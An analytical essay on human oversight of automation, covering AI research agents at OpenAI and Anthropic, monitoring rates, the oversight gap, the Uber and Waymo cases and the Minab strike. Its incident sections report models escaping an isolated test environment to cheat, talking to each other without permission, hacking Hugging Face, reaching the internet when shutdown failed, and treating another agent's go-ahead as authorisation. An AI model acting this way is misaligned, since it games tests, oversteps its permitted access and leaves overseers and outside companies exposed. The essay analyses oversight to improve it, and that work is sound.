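Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure is good evidence that agents often needed, or at least received, help with tasks of this length. It does not distinguish small corrections from new plans, or measure how many failed tasks might have succeeded with human help.

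OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of everything, especially giving technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of their output.

OpenAI measured that fraction in tokens, so it is a poor measure of who plans. If an agent writes a 300-token plan and then 60,000 tokens of code to carry it out, planning is about 0.5% of its output, even though the agent made the whole plan. OpenAI states that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale or deploy systems. That statement is more relevant, but it is the company's description of its own practice, and the token count doesn't confirm it.

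OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, frequent intervention doesn't count against the claim, though with enough direction the person would be doing the task. The published intervention figure is for tasks of under a day, so it doesn't show how much help the agents need on tasks that take several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it also describes as working under human supervision.

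### A scale of automation inside Anthropic

Later in September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee agents, and how they allocate computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). This combined the two traditions by applying a scale much like the driving levels to the work that Anthropic's capability threshold covers.

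According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to level AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level. Because both were Claude, they may have made the same mistakes, so the 26% would be easier to trust if a few human raters agreed with the assigned levels.

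One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Software therefore does nearly all of the blocking. An agent's action might be at level 5 with respect to the monitor and level 7 or higher with respect to any human. A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed misbehaviour, and only tests with planted misbehaviour would distinguish the two.

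METR's assessment provides a partial outside check. Lorica reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal surveys, staffing data and computing data. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the faster progress came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, provided that quarter excludes most of those parts. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations lasting access to monitor measures like these.

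### The same findings by stage

Neither company sorted its findings by the four stages of automation, so the table involves some judgement, especially for analysis.

| Stage | Claude Code users | OpenAI's researchers | Who does most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Claude reads files, but 21% of its stops are to get diagnostic information or test results | Agents monitor more runs than in January | Agents, with people filling gaps |
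| Analysing it | Claude works on faults, and users often supply context it lacks | Researchers ask colleagues for less technical help as they use agents more | Probably agents |
| Choosing an action | People make about 70% of planning decisions, Claude about 80% of execution decisions | People set priorities, according to the company | People for aims and approach, agents for details |
| Carrying it out | Claude takes about ten actions per prompt | Agents run for 3.1 workdays per human workday | Agents |

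In its first two stages, this profile is close to the one Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for air traffic control, but it differs in the last. Their controller radioed every instruction to the pilot, while people using these agents have kept the broad choices and handed over the execution, along with the hundreds of small choices it requires.

### Measuring authority directly

Many published figures on AI research count output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar figure from Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. These figures don't measure how much of the code engineers read, which could be all of it or none.

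Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that would also cover oversight, which in their sense means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their central idea is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose that 100 of the changes agents make each week need careful review and people review 80 of them, leaving a gap of 20. A year later, 300 changes need review each week and people review 150. People are doing almost twice as much oversight, but the gap has grown to 150. Automation could also narrow the gap, for example if agents make fewer errors than people did, or if researchers spend the time they save on checking. In practice, nobody can calculate the gap this precisely, because people disagree about how much oversight is worth the effort. Chan and colleagues avoid that dispute by looking at whether the need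 for oversight is rising or falling.

Four of their metrics bear most closely on authority.

| Metric | What a company would record | What it would show about authority |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take with each level of human approval, including none | Who has the right to decide |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A survey, at each major decision, of how AI was involved and how people oversaw it | Who shaped the decision in practice |
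| Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity, from time-tracking software | Whether people had time to use their authority |
| Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI-made work with defects, at each level of oversight | Whether using it made a difference |

Only the permission list measures authority in the strict sense. It is easy to compile, but it is also the easiest measure to satisfy without people actually making the decisions. Suppose a company's list requires a person to approve every large training run, but according to the survey and time records, people followed the agent's recommendation in 49 of the last 50 cases and spent four minutes on each. The agent is then very likely making the decisions, even though people have the authority. But a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of the agent's recommendations if they were excellent, so the defect rate is needed to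 tell whether the reviews were careful.

Chan and colleagues think the lists, the survey and the time records would be the most feasible starting points for companies, and that the retrospectives would take the most effort. They suggest that governments collect some of the more sensitive data, including the survey results, confidentially, which would help regulators more than the public. OpenAI's agent-workdays are closest to another metric Chan and colleagues propose, the distribution of computing power, which they treat as a sign of how much research is automated and not as a measure of oversight.

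### What usage records can validate

With a good log, researchers can see which level of a human factors scale was actually in force for each action and how often it changed. Morris and colleagues expect people to choose higher levels as models improve, and researchers could use such logs to test this. Anthropic's internal sessions fit that expectation so far. Between August and December 2025, success on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

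Logs can't show how well people cope when an agent fails unless the failure rate is also known. If users interrupt 9% of an agent's stretches of work and every interruption catches a fault, they catch nine in ten faults when 10% of the stretches contain one, but only three in ten when 30% do. Planted faults, or retrospectives like those Chan and colleagues propose, are therefore worth the effort.

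User-role scales describe particular moments better than they describe agents. The records show people approving, correcting and choosing between options, sometimes in one session, so these roles do occur in practice. But a log can't show whether an observer is reading along or has left.

Records of use can confirm that a model has an ability that a threshold describes, but they are poor evidence that it lacks one, since few customers will have tried to elicit it. OpenAI's figures show what researchers and agents achieve together, which is relevant to its High threshold for self-improvement, but they can't establish that an agent could replace the researcher. More agent-workdays don't prove faster progress either, and OpenAI acknowledges that the overall pace probably won't keep up with such metrics.

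The records are most useful for thresholds and rules that depend on how agents are used. For example, Anthropic has a reporting rule for fully autonomous internal research but doesn't define "fully autonomous". If the term meant AL5, none of the work the company measured in August would have qualified, but about a quarter might have if it meant AL4, where people only supervise.

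## What crashes and security incidents show

Unlike usage records, which mostly describe work that went well, crash and incident reports describe failures, often in enough detail to establish who was supposed to be watching and whether they were. The reports can therefore show whether a level or threshold gave people any warning, but they don't reliably show how often failures happen.

### A person assigned to watch

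On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a test operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

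The car is hard to place on the SAE scale, which rates a feature by the role its maker intends for the user. Uber was designing the system to drive the car by itself on routes the company had mapped, which would be level 4, but it gave the test operator the duties of a level 2 driver. Those duties better indicate who had authority that night.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

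The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A rough calculation supports this. The distance a driver needs to stop is:

distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the rate of braking. At 45 mph (about 20 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 59 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in about three seconds, so an operator who noticed the woman more than three seconds before impact could have stopped.

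However, 1.2 seconds is less than the reaction time alone. The design relied on the operator to handle the emergency, but an operator who waited for the system to reach its limits could have done almost nothing, even with her eyes on the road.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests, cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely used its cabin cameras to check that operators were watching. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate oversight among the contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the operator had inevitably lost vigilance after 72 routine trips around the test route, so it makes little sense to single her out. Losing vigilance may not be inevitable for any one person, but Uber could have predicted that some of its operators would stop watching,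 for reasons Bainbridge had explained in 1983.

Uber could have learned from a level 2 rating that safety depended on the operator's attention, but not how long that attention would last. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. These changes address what went wrong, but none would change the car's level of automation.

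### A driverless fleet and a closed freeway

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. They are level 4, which means the system must handle its own failures, but only in the conditions the company designed it for. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

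Waymo produced this comparison itself, and it depends on an estimate of how often people would have crashed in similar driving. Even if the true rate for human drivers were half that estimate, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. The cars have not driven enough miles for a similar comparison of deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, average human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance.

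On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

The cars were level 4 both on the freeway and in the city, and they stayed at that level when California and Waymo changed where they could drive. The level didn't indicate that freeway construction would be a problem, because it specifies only that a system has limits, not what they are. The injury record didn't indicate this either, since a car that drives into a closure and hits nothing isn't counted.

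The attempt to pass the patrol cars also involves police authority, which the SAE levels leave out. The levels divide the driving between the user and the system, but an officer can overrule both. A driverless car therefore has to recognise instructions from people who are neither its passengers nor its operators.

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers, and no person had told them to attack another company.

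One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The main one was an unreleased research model of similar scale, and OpenAI's account includes no threshold rating for it. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* that several outside experts thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not answer her questions about this. Tyler Johnson, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported the experts. He also saw a possible loophole, because the threshold requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels" and those used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe.

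The High rating gave some warning, since it meant that OpenAI already considered Sol a capable hacker. But the safeguards attached to that rating applied mainly to release and large-scale internal use, and these agents were taking a test. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of omitting the safeguards for internal use for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards were required depended on an ability for which the framework has no threshold.

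OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the agents throughout. The timeline shows how long it took them to use it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. Its leaders do not know about the message board, and testing later resumes |
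| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

On the 1978 list, the tests were closest to level 8, where the computer acts and tells people only if they ask. The agents' activity was recorded, but for most of that time nobody with the power to respond was reading the records. OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not during these tests. It had also left off the protections it gives customers, including a reviewer model that checks agents' actions.

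OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because the company made its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The model would get the same rating under a capability threshold in both cases, although one setup was far more dangerous than the other.

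The agents also confused one another about who had authority. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but then treated another agent's message telling it to go ahead as authorisation. Requiring an agent to wait for approval is of little use if it accepts approval from anyone. Some agents refused to take part at all.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company responded to the intrusion. It replaced the affected credentials, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and improved its alerts so that a severe one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face had no say in how closely anyone supervised these agents. The user-role scales don't include a role for a company in its position, and a capability rating is useful to it only if someone publishes the rating first.

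### Two pauses and a faster stop

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after this incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The company began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Under another new rule, as OpenAI describes it, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. This reverses the default at level 6 of the human factors scale, where the machine proceeds unless a person objects in time.

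The next failure came within weeks. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September monitoring flagged a research model's internet access within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about another two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and the weak point was now the automatic shutdown. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient.

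In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company was also reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

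Before then, OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It was better to find these problems in a planned test than in another incident, but they show that OpenAI's first attempt at a stronger barrier was inadequate.

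By November, OpenAI had organised its safeguards by stage, covering research, internal use and outside release. Models in the research stage now train offline, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. This stage matters most here because an unreleased model under test now gets protections designed for testing, whatever its threshold rating.

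The 35-second stop for research jobs comes from a new central system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system also halts models' output if it fails, which addresses September's problem. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or software has decided to stop the job. If an alert took 15 minutes, as it did in September, and staff then used the full 30 minutes to check it, the model would run for more than 45 minutes. Automatic stopping removes most of that delay, but it gives software the authority to interrupt work when the software may be mistaken.

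### The strike on a school in Minab

Military cases are harder to assess because little of the evidence is public. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the data company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

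Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If a system proposes a target and waits for a person to approve it, the choice is at level 5 of the 1978 list. But Amodei was describing the intended arrangement and could not confirm what had happened in this case.

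In the Minab case, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is too early to treat Minab as an established case of automation failure. Even if the intelligence was outdated, people might have relied on it without any AI.

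The reports and the claim about human control could both be true, because a person can approve every strike while relying on a wrong description of the building. In the four-stage model, approving a strike is part of choosing an action, while outdated intelligence is a fault in gathering or analysing information. A level of automation assigned only to the choice of action would not reveal that fault. Anthropic's capability thresholds for Claude would not reveal it either, because they concern matters such as biological weapons and automated research, not whether a model identifies a building correctly.

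The pace may have affected how carefully people checked. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But if fifty teams divided the work evenly, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war began. The statement that "a human makes the final decision" describes who had authority, but not how well they could use it. To determine that, an investigation would need to establish how many people reviewed this target, how long they took, what they could see, and what happened to the reported warnings.

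### What case reports leave out

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so if an Uber operator looked up in time, or an OpenAI engineer stopped an odd test after ten minutes, there was probably no public report. Some serious cases may also stay hidden. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and a less watchful victim might never have noticed.

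Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In late May, an agent's odd message was one of many things competing for attention at OpenAI, and only later events made it important. Hindsight affects judgements about blame as well. The NTSB states that it does not assign blame, but many readers will take "probable cause" to mean exactly that. The Tempe operator had no statistical reason to trust the car after 72 uneventful trips. If each trip had a 4% chance of a serious failure, she would still have had about a one in twenty chance of seeing none:

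0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05

A person who has just completed the seventy-second trip is unlikely to think of it that way.

The largest gap in crash and incident records is usually the lack of data on how often the system operated without incident. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's 40 test cars in Tempe had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor. Nobody can tell whether that is many or few without knowing how many miles the cars drove. State officials told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing cars in Arizona.

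For agents, missing counts could even reverse a conclusion. Suppose that eight of ten known incidents involve agents that act first and report afterwards, and two involve agents that ask for approval. The first arrangement looks worse. But if those agents do 95% of the work, they cause incidents at about a fifth of the rate of the others:

(8/95) / (2/5) ≈ 0.21

Even then, the two groups might be doing different kinds of work.

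A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Tempe crash shows that assigning a person to monitor a machine doesn't ensure that anyone is monitoring it, and the July incident shows that a model can do serious damage before its developer has released it or published a rating. To compare levels or thresholds, researchers would need counts of ordinary use as well as failures. Waymo publishes its miles driven alongside its crashes. AI companies could similarly publish how many hours their agents run under each permission setting, including during tests, and how many incidents occur at each.
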